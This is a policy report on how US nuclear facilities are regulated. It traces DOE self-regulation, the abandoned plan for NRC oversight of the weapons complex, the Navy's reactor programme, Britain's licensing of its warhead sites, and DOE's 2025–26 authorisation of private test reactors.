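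The Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Konisky and Teodoro chose these because a public hospital's boilers do much the same job as a private hospital's. The Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. For each facility and year, they estimated how public ownership affected violations, controlling for factors such as the facility's size, its violations the year before, recent enforcement against it, and the income and racial makeup of the county. They also controlled for differences between states and years.

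Public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to be out of compliance with the Clean Air Act and 20 percent more likely to have high-priority violations, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Each gap is only about one percentage point, since about 11 percent of the plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a given year and about 5 percent had high-priority violations.

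The gap was wider for water utilities, particularly for failures to take samples or report results. Utilities averaged 0.69 such violations a year, and public ownership added about 0.18. Konisky and Teodoro considered these monitoring violations a better test of management than contaminated water, which can have causes that no manager controls.

Regulators were also more lenient with public violators. Summarizing their results, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) reported that public power plants and hospitals in violation were about 20 percent less likely to be fined than private ones. The public facilities were almost as likely to receive some kind of punitive sanction, though, so regulators seem to have avoided fines more than reprimands.

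The economists Wallsten and Kosec had concluded in 2008 that ownership made little difference to water utilities' compliance. Konisky and Teodoro disputed that reading and found several differences by ownership in the same results. In 2018 Allaire, Wu and Lall examined health violations at 17,900 American water systems from 1982 to 2015 and also found better compliance under private ownership. Their study supports Konisky and Teodoro's result for water but does not test their result for power plants and hospitals.

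Applying these findings to warhead plants requires caution. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the power plants, 49 of the hospitals and 73 of the water utilities were federal. The enforcement results were also less consistent when separated by level of government. Public hospitals and utilities may take on harder jobs that private companies avoid, which the county figures would only partly capture. Most importantly, every facility in the study had an outside regulator, so the study can't show whether self-regulation would have produced more or fewer violations. It does give a reason to expect regulators to have more trouble with a government operator than with a company.

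### The plan to give the NRC the weapons complex

A February 1994 bill, sponsored by the chairman of the House committee on natural resources, would have required an NRC licence for every new DOE weapons or research facility. It never reached a vote. DOE asked for time to study the idea, and in January 1995 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary set up an advisory committee led by John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, and Gerard Scannell, a former head of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

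That December the committee recommended outside regulation of almost every aspect of safety at DOE's nuclear facilities. It cited the contamination and the enormous cost of cleanup as "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed", and concluded that DOE had used secrecy to deflect public scrutiny. The committee wanted OSHA to protect workers, but it could not agree on who should regulate nuclear safety and left a choice between the NRC and a strengthened Board.

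An internal DOE group then developed two options. The first would permanently split regulation between the NRC and the Board, costing the two agencies $50–60 million a year. The second would abolish the Board and give the whole job to the NRC, at $150–200 million a year. O'Leary chose the second. On December 20, 1996, DOE announced that it would ask Congress for the necessary law, according to later remarks by NRC chairman Shirley Jackson at a public meeting.

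The plan would have taken a little over ten years. Energy and research facilities would move to the NRC in the first five, along with a few weapons and cleanup sites. The rest of the cleanup programme would follow in the next five, and the weapons plants would come last. The NRC endorsed the idea in March 1997 on condition that Congress gave it the money and staff. In 1998 *Successful Transition of DOE*, by the lawyers Reynolds, Curtiss and Echols, described some form of NRC regulation as "virtually inevitable".

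By then O'Leary had left office without sending Congress a bill, and her successor, Federico Peña, wanted a trial first. He and Jackson signed an agreement on November 21, 1997, for two years of "simulated regulation" at six to ten sites. NRC staff would inspect each site against the standards they thought suitable and report their findings, but could not enforce anything. The trial left out the weapons research and production facilities, which had prompted most of the argument. Moler (1998), the acting Energy Secretary, told the Board that DOE had excluded them after consulting the congressional committees that oversaw them.

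### What the pilots found

The NRC completed only three pilots: the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, a centre at Oak Ridge that produces heavy radioactive elements, and a pool at Savannah River that stores used reactor fuel. The table draws on *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Jones, 1999). The Oak Ridge cost is DOE's total of $7–23 million minus the costs for the other two sites.

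| Site | NRC's finding | DOE's estimate of the one-time cost | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley | Ready for a licence immediately | $170,000 | Another $75 million to dismantle two old accelerators |
| Oak Ridge centre | Ready for a licence immediately | About $1.5–10 million | $4 million for radiation alarms |
| Savannah River fuel pool | Some changes needed first, but nothing that required prompt correction | $5.3–12.8 million | How many waivers the NRC would grant |

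OSHA, which joined the pilots at Berkeley and Oak Ridge, found more problems. It counted 75 violations at Oak Ridge, 54 of them serious and two requiring immediate action. It calculated simulated fines of $75,000 for Oak Ridge and $58,000 for Berkeley. OSHA officials said they would expect about the same results at commercial sites of similar size.

Jones thought DOE had inflated its cost estimates. The $75 million for taking apart the accelerators at Berkeley came from a 1992 laboratory report. The laboratory had always planned to do this work and had already started, and recycling materials had cut the expected cost by about half. DOE feared that the NRC would require it to finish sooner. The NRC had told DOE that it would probably waive that requirement and the one for alarms at Oak Ridge, but DOE still counted both as possible costs of outside regulation.

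DOE's best evidence for high costs came from two uranium enrichment plants that had already moved to the NRC. Preparing them had cost about $254 million, but much of that was needed to meet DOE's existing standards. DOE's breakdown in Moler's letter attributed about $126 million to NRC requirements and the rest to DOE standards. The NRC put the DOE share higher, at about $200 million.

Secretary Bill Richardson ended DOE's support for outside regulation in February 1999. He wrote to Congress that the pilots had not demonstrated many of the expected benefits, and that the costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh the benefits. In September 1998, DOE had promised GAO a bill covering some of its civilian laboratories. DOE and the NRC had planned a joint report on the pilots, but the NRC disagreed so strongly with DOE's cost estimates that it wrote a separate report.

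### The arguments for and against

DOE had practical objections besides cost. Moler asked who would hold the licence. If the contractor held it, DOE would struggle to replace a bad contractor, because few companies would compete for a contract that also required a licence transfer. Many DOE buildings were old and lacked accurate drawings, so even working out whether they met modern standards would be expensive. Some hazards, such as tanks of radioactive waste, can't be shut down and remain after work stops. These are real problems, though most concern how to write a licence. Speaking for the NRC in *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, Dicus (1999) told Congress that the agency had precedents for licensing DOE, the contractor or both.

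The NRC's case rested on the conflict of interest. Dicus argued that outside regulation would remove it, hold DOE and its contractors to a single stable set of rules, and open more of the process to the public. DOE might also save money by cutting its own safety oversight to the level of an ordinary corporate owner. The pilots had covered no defence facilities, but she said the NRC could be the sole outside regulator of DOE's nuclear safety if Congress gave it the authority, money and staff. She added that "we do not seek this additional work". She conceded that DOE's requirements, when people followed them, gave about the same protection as the NRC's. That helped DOE's case as much as her own, although PF-4 later showed how much this protection depends on people following the requirements.

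The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board was the most determined opponent of outside regulation. In a report requested by Congress, the Board (1998) argued that the greatest danger was delay, because opponents of nuclear weapons could use licensing hearings to tie up a plant for years. It also argued that the NRC could overrule the President and Congress on a matter of national security by refusing a license, and that fining DOE would only take money away from safety. The Board thought that advice was working well enough, since no Secretary had yet rejected any of its recommendations, and it had told Congress in 1996 that it needed no further powers.

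The Board had an interest in the outcome, as O'Leary's plan would have abolished it. Its point about delay is still serious, but Congress could have followed RCRA's example and let the President exempt a weapons plant from licensing for a year at a time, publicly and with reasons. The Board's confidence in advice now seems less justified, given the rejected recommendation and the refusals of access that followed.

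*Regulation of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (DiNunno, 2002) defended the existing system in more detail. DiNunno, a former Board member, had served on O'Leary's advisory committee and dissented from its report. He pointed out that DOE and the NRC took their radiation standards from the same federal guidance, and that DOE's most hazardous defence facilities now operated under written agreements with their contractors, which he considered equivalent to licences. But nobody outside DOE signed these agreements, and an outside signature is the most important feature of a licence. DiNunno admitted that, given the department's history, sceptics had reason to wonder how long its better behaviour would last.

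GAO supported outside regulation, at least for facilities like those in the pilots. Jones found DOE's worries about working with the NRC "curious", because the NRC was already licensing, certifying or reviewing more than 20 DOE projects and activities.

Congress returned to the question on a smaller scale in its spending bill for fiscal year 2002, which directed DOE to plan how to transfer regulation of its ten civilian science laboratories to the NRC and OSHA. DOE officials told GAO in 2002 that the department was "neutral", because the Secretary did not have enough information to decide. DiNunno dismissed the transfer as "more symbolic than substantive", since the laboratories held only a small share of DOE's nuclear facilities. By May 2003 DOE had again concluded that the costs would exceed the benefits. GAO had again disagreed, but the laboratories stayed under DOE regulation.

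### Why Congress acted on waste but not on nuclear safety

The damage from waste was visible by 1992. Mercury, solvents and uranium had reached creeks and groundwater near the plants, and residents could ask their representatives who was responsible. A nuclear safety regulator, by contrast, mostly prevents accidents that haven't happened yet, and DOE could answer calls for one by saying that its recent record was good.

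States also wanted the power to regulate waste. They had attorneys general who could sue, as Ohio did, and senators who could sponsor a bill. The NRC was the obvious candidate to regulate nuclear safety, but it was willing, not eager, to take on the role, and governors had little to gain if it succeeded.

The 1992 Act also required a smaller legal change than NRC regulation would have. RCRA already covered federal agencies, and *LEAF v. Hodel* had settled that this included weapons plants, so the Act mainly added penalties for breaking rules DOE already had to follow. To put DOE under the NRC, Congress would have had to remove the licensing exemption in the Atomic Energy Act and, by Moler's account, deal with dozens of other statutory provisions.

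Outside licensing could also interrupt weapons production. An NRC refusal to license a pit plant would hold up warheads, which seldom happens when a state fines DOE over a leaking drum. The defence committees never took up the 1994 bill, and they already had the Board as an alternative.

Warhead production was probably the main reason the weapons plants stayed under DOE, but it can't explain why the science laboratories did too. They make no warheads, and the NRC was ready to license one of them, Berkeley, at once. DOE objected to outside regulation of the laboratories, and hardly anyone outside the department had much to gain by insisting on it.

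## US naval reactors and British weapons sites as contrasting cases

The US Navy runs about as many nuclear reactors as the whole American power industry. None of them needs an NRC licence, and the Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident, which suggests that self-regulation need not fail. The British case suggests that weapons plants can work under a licence, since Britain makes its nuclear warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield, which both hold licences from the civil nuclear regulator.

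### One director for the Navy's reactors

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, is a joint programme of the Navy and the Department of Energy (DOE). DOE's *Powering the Navy* describes the programme's "total responsibility" for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, from research and design onwards. At the end of 2025 the fleet had 69 nuclear-powered submarines, 12 nuclear-powered carriers and 3 moored training ships, according to the programme's *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes* (2026). Each carrier has two reactors and each of the other vessels has one, for a total of 96 reactors, compared with 94 licensed commercial power reactors.

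US naval reactors need no license because the Atomic Energy Act exempts military reactors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no jurisdiction over them either, so on paper a submarine reactor gets less outside scrutiny than a warhead bay at the Pantex weapons plant.

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the programme and ran it for more than three decades. When Rickover left, President Reagan preserved his arrangements in Executive Order 12344. Under the order (Reagan Library, 1982), one person directs the programme in both the Department of Energy and the Department of the Navy, and must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. The President approves the appointment, which lasts eight years unless the two secretaries agree to shorten or extend it. Congress then provided by statute that the order stays in force "until changed by law" (OpenJurist, *50 U.S.C. § 2511*),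 so a later President cannot revoke it alone. The director is also a deputy administrator of NNSA, with a right of direct access to the Energy Secretary.

These terms give the director unusual freedom to say no. A Navy Secretary who wants a submarine back at sea must get the Energy Secretary's agreement before dismissing a director who thinks its reactor needs more work. Fleet commanders, who decide where the ships go, have no authority over the technical rules.

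The director still has to worry about production, though, because Naval Reactors must also meet the Navy's requirements for new propulsion plants, as the Department of Energy (2025) told Congress in its budget request. The director is responsible for a late submarine reactor much as NNSA is responsible for a late warhead.

The programme owes much of its reputation to its strict control of its people. Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself, and his successors have continued to do so. Headquarters engineers decide technical questions that other organizations would leave to a shipyard, and headquarters has its own representatives at the yards. Experienced nuclear officers regularly examine each ship's reactor crew by watching drills and reviewing records.

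Strict control doesn't prevent every failure. In 2007 the Navy found through its internal checks that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped daily tests of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records to hide it. The fraud had gone on for weeks by then. The Navy removed the captain and punished members of the crew.

The NRC does have a small advisory role. It and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, have reviewed the designs of naval reactors for new classes of ship. But the NRC can't refuse permission to build a reactor, and it doesn't check how the crew runs it at sea.

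### More than 7,000 reactor-years, by the Navy's own count

Naval Reactors claims that its reactors have run for a combined total of more than 7,000 years without a reactor accident. This is a very good record, but it proves less than one might expect from such a large number.

If every reactor had the same chance, p, of a serious accident each year, the chance of seeing none in 7,000 reactor-years would be roughly e^(−7000p), which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 in 2,300. The Navy's accident-free record therefore makes a much higher rate unlikely. But even at that rate, a fleet of 96 reactors would have an accident about every 24 years. American commercial power reactors have had one large meltdown, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the difference between none and one is too small to show that the Navy's approach is safer than licensing.

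The claim also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines with everyone aboard, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968, and blames neither loss on a reactor accident. But the Thresher's reactor probably shut down while the submarine was flooding, which would have left the crew without the power they needed to reach the surface.

Reported radioactive releases are also very low. The Navy aims to keep releases to "the minimum practicable", particularly within twelve miles of shore, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's *U.S. Navy Report of Environmental Monitoring in Sasebo, Yokosuka, and Nakagusuku Wan* (2026), which covers three areas in Japan. For decades the program's annual reports have put the whole fleet's releases of long-lived gamma radioactivity within the twelve-mile zone at less than 0.002 curie a year. Measured by activity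 alone, that is about what 2,000 household smoke detectors contain. The figure leaves out tritium, which doesn't emit gamma rays.

Nearly all these numbers come from the programme itself. For example, its own staff prepared its latest *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026), and its director, Admiral W. J. Houston, approved it.

Outside agencies have checked parts of the programme's record. The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed harbours that nuclear ships use. In 1991, GAO told Congress that it had found no significant deficiencies in safety and environmental practices at the programme's laboratories and sites, in contrast to its usual testimony about DOE. GAO's latest audit, *Environmental Liabilities* (2026), covered the cleanup of four Naval Reactors sites, which the programme expects to cost $6.5 billion, according to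 ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026). The audit dealt with old buildings and soil, so it provides little evidence about whether a submarine's reactor is safe today.

Secrecy limits how much more outsiders can check. The design of naval fuel and many details of how the ships operate are classified, so an outsider can measure radioactivity in harbour mud but can't calculate how close a reactor has come to failing. The public can read about a broken detector seal at Pantex because the Board's inspectors publish weekly reports. Nobody publishes similar reports about submarines.

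Harbour monitoring can miss small leaks. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine USS Houston had been leaking traces of radioactivity for about two years, including on visits to Japan. The leak was probably harmless, but monitoring in the ports had not caught it. The public learned of it because the Navy found and announced it.

A large accident would be much harder to hide than a near miss, because so many sailors, shipyard workers and foreign ports are involved. The claim that there has never been a large accident is therefore believable, but the public has much less reason for confidence about near misses.

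### What a larger organization could copy

Naval Reactors shows that an organization can get good results without a licence, but not that self-regulation usually produces them. The US Army also ran its reactors without licences, and in January 1961 one of them, the SL-1 in Idaho, exploded and killed its three operators. The Soviet navy regulated itself too and had several serious reactor accidents, including an explosion during refuelling at Chazhma Bay in 1985 that killed ten people. So the absence of an outside licence can't explain the US Navy's success.

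Some of what made the naval reactors program work would be fairly easy to copy. Congress could give the head of safety at another agency an eight-year term, require a technical background, and forbid any one Secretary to dismiss that person. It could put these rules in a statute, unlike DOE's safety orders, which are not statutory. An agency could also station representatives at its contractors' sites who report to the technical staff at headquarters and have no part in the production schedule.

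The narrow scope of the Navy's work is much harder to copy. The Navy uses only pressurized water reactors, in a few classes of ship, so a lesson from one vessel often applies to dozens of others. DOE's weapons sites handle plutonium, tritium, high explosives and decades of mixed waste, often in one-of-a-kind buildings, so no director could know all of that work as thoroughly as Rickover knew his reactors.

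The Navy also has stronger reasons to be careful. Its crews live close to the reactors, and a serious accident could close foreign ports to nuclear ships, so the Navy needs safety for its mission as well as for the people nearby. An organization whose mistakes would mainly hurt other people, or would take years to show up, would need something else to keep it careful.

This arrangement also depends on who the director is. The long term of office and legal protection would also make a director who cared too much about delivery hard to remove, and no outside regulator could stop the work.

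### How Britain came to license its warhead factories

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes and maintains Britain's warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield, used to be in much the same position as DOE's weapons sites. It had Crown immunity, which protects the British state from prosecution, and was responsible for its own health and safety, as The Independent reported in the 1990s.

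In October 1994 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reported on AWE and recommended licensing both sites under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the law that covers civil power stations. The government agreed, and defence minister Roger Freeman promised Parliament that it would move towards licensing in 1997 (Hansard, 1995). After a change of government, defence minister John Spellar announced that AWE would be licensed from July 1, 1997, bringing it "within the same regulatory regime as civil nuclear sites" (Hansard, 1997).

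Britain went from recommendation to licence in under three years, during the same decade that DOE tried NRC regulation and gave up on it. Britain had the easier job, with only two sites to license. But its warhead factories did the same kind of secret and urgent work as the American ones, and Britain was maintaining a nuclear deterrent at the time.

The licence went to Hunting-BRAE, the company that managed AWE under contract. Nuclear Engineering International explains that under British law only a corporate body can hold a nuclear site licence. A company, unlike the Ministry of Defence, can also be taken to court for breaking the licence's terms.

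AWE plc, which runs the sites today, later became the licence holder. It kept the licence when the Ministry of Defence took over its ownership in July 2021. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over nuclear licensing from HSE, and its *Site Report* for October 2021 to January 2022 describes inspections under the same Act and licence conditions as before. AWE plc was still on ONR's register of licensed sites after the change of ownership. Keeping the licence with the operating company also eases a problem that DOE raised in the 1990s, when it feared that each change of contractor would mean transferring a licence, because the company can change owners and keep its licence.

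Public ownership does make fines less useful, since a fine on AWE plc now only moves government money around.

### What the licence requires

Every British nuclear site licence comes with a standard set of conditions, and breaking one is a criminal offence, according to HSE's *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*. Most conditions leave the details to the company, which must devise adequate arrangements for some part of the work, such as maintenance, emergencies or the supervision of operations, and follow them. The regulator judges both the arrangements and whether people follow them.

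AWE therefore writes many of its own procedures, much as a DOE contractor does, but it has to satisfy ONR. For instance, it needed ONR's formal agreement before it could put a new safety justification for the whole Aldermaston site into effect (ONR 2022). It also had to ask ONR to agree to a new safety justification for its Uranium Technology Centre after a periodic review found safety shortfalls there. At Pantex, the contractor would take such a request to NNSA, which is also responsible for the warhead programme.

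The regulator also looks at management. Before AWE's 2025 reorganization into business units took effect, ONR (2025) checked that the company was paying enough attention to safety. This is fairly intrusive for a civil body at a weapons factory, but ONR had reason to check, because in June 2019 it had served two improvement notices on AWE over how the company assessed the risks of reorganizing.

### Civil inspectors in secret buildings

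Inspectors at AWE hold the security clearances needed to enter its buildings and read its documents. Otherwise, their inspections are much like those at a power station.

On February 11, 2026, for example, the site inspector and specialists in radiological protection, criticality and human factors (the study of how people make mistakes at work) visited part of Aldermaston to check how AWE controlled work and protected people from radiation. They had told AWE in advance what they planned to cover and asked for documents, which arrived on time, according to ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026). That year, American officials and the Board spent months arguing over whether the Board could see a set of engineering reviews.

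ONR then publishes a record of the inspection with the secrets removed. In one record, ONR calls a building only "A**" and does not say what it is for. ONR still reports that AWE had reviewed the building's safety adequately but had failed to send human factors specialists to walk through it as part of the review.

This openness has limits. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, noted that the regulator's public reports on AWE seemed to rest on fuller classified ones. Outsiders can't check whether the public reports summarize them fairly. But the inspectors can see the classified material, and they don't work for the Ministry of Defence. They usually present their reports at AWE's liaison committee, where local representatives can question them. They also meet the workforce's safety representatives, so employees can raise a problem without going through AWE's managers.

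### What the Ministry of Defence still regulates

The licence covers the sites and the work on them, but not warhead design, the road convoys that carry warheads, submarine reactors at sea, or the naval base on the Clyde where the missile submarines are stationed. ONR's security role is limited to civil sites, so it doesn't judge whether AWE's guards and fences are good enough.

Most of this falls to the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), which is part of the Ministry of Defence. Where the law exempts defence activities, the ministry's policy is to make arrangements "at least as good as those required by legislation", so far as is practicable, according to DNSR (2026). The ministry therefore regulates itself, but DNSR authorizes military sites under conditions modelled on those an outside regulator sets for civil licences.

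The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR) oversees Vulcan, a former test station for submarine reactors in the north of Scotland. In the first quarter of 2026, DNSR visited the site once, inspected its maintenance arrangements and took no enforcement action. DNSR publishes quarterly reports on the site, which the US Navy does not do for its reactors, but DNSR's inspectors and the site's operator both answer to the Defence Secretary.

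Britain licenses more of its submarine programme than the United States does. The licensed sites include the Barrow yard that builds the submarines, the Devonport dockyard that refits them, and Rolls-Royce's reactor factories in Derby, according to ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025). In 2019 the company that runs Devonport was fined £666,667 after ONR prosecuted it over an incident there.

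Civil and military regulators have overlapping responsibilities at Aldermaston and Burghfield, and they sometimes inspect together. One of ONR's stated aims is effective joint regulation with DNSR, the Environment Agency and HSE's explosives specialists. AWE, the company that runs both sites, has to satisfy all four regulators.

### Twelve years of enhanced attention

ONR places each licensed site in one of three levels of attention: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. According to ONR's *Nuclear site returns to routine regulatory attention after safety improvements* (2025), it moved Aldermaston to enhanced attention in 2013 because of ageing buildings and delays in replacing them. ONR returned the site to routine attention in March 2025, crediting better leadership, better maintenance and progress in taking old plants out of service.

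ONR let the country's only warhead manufacturer carry on in poor buildings for twelve years, longer than Los Alamos ran PF-4 with a deficient criticality programme. A sceptic could fairly say that the licence made little difference, and a regulator of a weapons site will always know what the government would lose if it closed. But new nuclear buildings take many years anywhere, and ONR had other tools to use in the meantime.

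ONR has used several of its enforcement powers against AWE. AWE pleaded guilty to a safety offence and was fined £1 million in 2018 after an electrical accident at Aldermaston in 2017. In October 2024 ONR served an improvement notice after workers who weren't following the handling procedures damaged an explosive component while assembling it for a test, according to Ground News' *AWE resolves safety notice over explosive handling breach*. AWE had to improve its planning and supervision before ONR would close the notice. In the year to March 2025, two of the five incidents in the British nuclear industry that met ONR's threshold for a formal investigation happened at Aldermaston.

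ONR is also prosecuting the contractor Balfour Beatty over a worker's death on a construction project at AWE. The company pleaded not guilty on March 18, 2026, according to ONR (2026), which expected a trial date to follow.

Both AWE sites had routine ratings in ONR's published table dated March 31, 2025, and ONR still described AWE as in routine attention when it inspected Aldermaston in June 2026. Ratings from individual inspections have been more mixed. Burghfield got a green rating in January 2026 for its control of operations in a warhead assembly area, according to ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Burghfield* (2026). At Aldermaston, ONR gave two amber ratings, which mean it wants improvements, after the February inspection and another for an emergency exercise on April 15.

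The AWE record shows that a nuclear weapons site can be licensed. Civil inspectors with the power to refuse permission and prosecute have worked at Aldermaston and Burghfield since 1997, and Britain has kept its deterrent throughout. Whether licensing made the sites safer is unknown, because there is no way to tell how safe they would have been under self-regulation.

The British government has accepted all 47 recommendations of a review aimed at making nuclear regulation simpler and faster, and the Ministry of Defence has begun to carry them out, according to UA.News' *MoD begins implementing Fingleton Review recommendations*. One step is to choose a lead regulator where several now share the work, ahead of a planned move to a single Commission for Nuclear Regulation. That could spare AWE some duplicated reviews, but how independent its oversight is will depend on which regulator leads.

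Responsibility for ONR was also due to pass from the Department for Work and Pensions to the energy department on August 1, 2026, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). The energy department also promotes new nuclear power stations, so the move brings back some of the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power that led to the AEC's breakup. The risk is greater for civil reactors than for Aldermaston and Burghfield, because a different department still owns AWE and is its only major customer.

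## Private reactors authorized by the Department of Energy instead of licensed

DOE can approve reactors without an NRC licence, and for fifty years it used this power for a handful of reactors, mostly on government land. On May 23, 2025, President Trump told the department to use the same power for reactors that private companies design, pay for and hope to sell. By late November 2026, five of these reactors had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. By then the NRC had also adopted a rule that lets companies reuse the results when they apply for a commercial licence.

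### The orders of May 2025

Three of Trump's orders that day changed who approves reactors. Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), directed the Energy Secretary to approve at least three reactors in a pilot programme outside the national laboratories, with the goal of all three reaching criticality by July 4, 2026.

The order also gave each approved applicant a team of officials to speed up its application. The team includes anyone in DOE with authority to "deconflict, oppose, or approve the application", and each member reports directly to the Secretary. An official who can refuse an application therefore also has a duty to help the applicant.

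Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), gave the Army until September 30, 2028, to start running an Army-regulated reactor at a domestic base. It also told DOE to authorize privately funded reactors at DOE sites for powering AI infrastructure and other purposes. DOE was to start designating AI data centres at its sites as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate, so a company's data centre could gain defence status because of where it was located.

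In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complained that the NRC charged applicants by the hour and that only two of the reactors it had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He ordered staff cuts, an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor, and a faster route for designs that DOE or the Defense Department had already tested.

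### Does a start-up's test reactor belong to DOE?

The Atomic Energy Act requires any "person" who runs a reactor to have a licence, but its definition of "person" excludes DOE, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Beyond the NRC* (2026). Section 110 also exempts contractors working "under contract with and for the account of" the department, but section 202 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 keeps commercial demonstration reactors under NRC licensing. The administration therefore had to argue that a start-up's reactor was part of DOE's work and was not a demonstration reactor.

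Trump dealt with the demonstration problem by formally finding that testing advanced reactors under DOE would count as research, as long as they produced no commercial electric power. His reasoning was that hardly any such reactors existed in America, so the tests would establish "fundamental technological viability". He tied the reactors to DOE through the department's "sufficient control" over them. Section 110 doesn't contain that phrase, and the order treats contracts for DOE's account as only one example of such control.

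The research finding is hard to reconcile with how DOE advertised the programme. Its request for applications stated that the aim was research and "not demonstrate reactors for commercial suitability", according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE opens pilot program to authorize test reactors outside national labs*. It also offered companies a fast track to an NRC licence "and hence, commercialization", according to the society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025). Aalo Atomics, one of the companies DOE chose, said in a statement carried by Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says* that its test reactor had a full-scale core and demonstrated the nuclear components of the units it plans to sell to AI data centres. But most successful research reactors later help someone build a commercial one, so a company's hope of profit can't by itself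 settle whether its reactor is for research.

A research purpose alone does not exempt a private reactor either. The NRC licenses universities' research reactors, and slides from GAIN (2024), a DOE programme that helps nuclear companies, put "non-government research reactors" under the NRC. The exemption therefore depends on the company's agreement with DOE. But the companies pay for construction, testing and decommissioning themselves, so it is odd to call the reactors "for the account of" the department. Garvey doubted in 2015 that an agreement under which DOE buys nothing would qualify. DOE could reply that it receives test data and can stop the work.

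Under the NRC rules that Garvey described, the exemption also depends on location. A contractor working away from a site the government owns or controls qualifies only if the NRC makes a finding about the law and public safety. One of the pilot reactors is at its company's own facility in Lockhart, Texas. Without that finding, DOE would have to argue that its agreement gives it control of the site, or that the statute exempts the reactor regardless of the NRC's rules.

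*Officials defend expanded roles for DOE, Pentagon in licensing reactors* (Camacho, 2025) also reports critics' objections that the change defied Congress's intentions in creating the NRC and could politicize safety reviews. Officials at both departments replied that they had decades of experience reviewing reactors. The legal case looks fairly good for a brief physics test on DOE land, but weaker for a full-power prototype of a commercial product on a company's own site.

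### Eleven projects and five approvals

DOE picked 11 projects from ten companies on August 12, 2025. Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor* lists the companies as Aalo, Antares, Atomic Alchemy, Deep Fission, Last Energy, Natura, Oklo (with two projects), Radiant, Terrestrial Energy and Valar Atomics. In April 2026, an eleventh company, Deployable Energy, joined through a successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad.

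A company needs five approvals from DOE, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). It signs a partnership agreement, then a nuclear safety design agreement. DOE reviews a preliminary version of the documented safety analysis, then the final one, and holds a readiness review before startup. The later steps resemble the process for a warhead bay at Pantex, and DOE describes its process as "fundamentally similar" to the NRC's. The biggest difference is that the official who approves the reactor works for a Secretary with a presidential deadline.

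About 30 DOE experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC were reviewing the 11 designs in January 2026, according to *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026). DOE also borrowed staff from its cleanup programme, which had lost a third of its federal workforce in two years. DOE credited 17 of that programme's employees with taking part in readiness reviews for the microreactors.

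### Rules that the companies saw before the public did

While companies were designing their reactors, officials, mainly at Idaho National Laboratory, rewrote the orders that would govern them. As with Project Velocity, DOE could do this without public comment. It gave the companies the new orders but did not publish them.

Brumfiel obtained more than a dozen of the new orders and found that DOE had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. Seven security directives totaling more than 500 pages became one 23-page order, which dropped the old limits on guards' working hours and the detailed requirements for firearms training. DOE no longer required a named engineer to take responsibility for each critical safety system. It had prohibited discharging radioactivity into non-federal sanitary sewers, with a few exceptions, but now said only that companies should avoid it. DOE also raised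 the worker radiation dose that triggered a required accident investigation.

The orders also dropped ALARA, apparently as early as August 2025, months before Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved ending it. This helps explain why accounts of ALARA's status at DOE conflicted.

Some of DOE's cuts to its orders were probably sensible, because a microreactor running at almost no power holds far less radioactive material than the large research reactors the older orders also had to cover. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office under President Biden, agreed that ALARA was worth reconsidering. But she called the other changes "very clearly a loosening" and thought DOE should have opened them to public discussion. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, pointed out that the old orders told companies how to comply with other laws. Without that guidance, a company that followed the new sewer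 rule could end up violating the Clean Water Act.

DOE said the early copies of the orders were part of an "iterative effort" with the companies, though the copies had "Approved" on their covers. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that DOE made the orders public in February 2026, after a freedom-of-information request. By then, two companies had completed their preliminary safety analyses.

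### Which reactors have gone critical

The table lists the five private reactors that had gone critical by November 22, 2026, and the two closest to doing so. The dates come from announcements by DOE and the companies and from trade reporting, including ExchangeMonitor's *Valar Atomics becomes second company to have advanced unit reach criticality* (2026) and the American Nuclear Society's *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* (2026).

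| Company and reactor | Site | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Antares, Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | Critical June 4 |
| Valar Atomics, Ward 250 | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | Critical June 18 |
| Deployable Energy, Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | Critical June 30 |
| Aalo, Critical Test Reactor | Idaho National Laboratory | Critical July 4 |
| Oklo, Groves | Lockhart, Texas | Critical August 5 |
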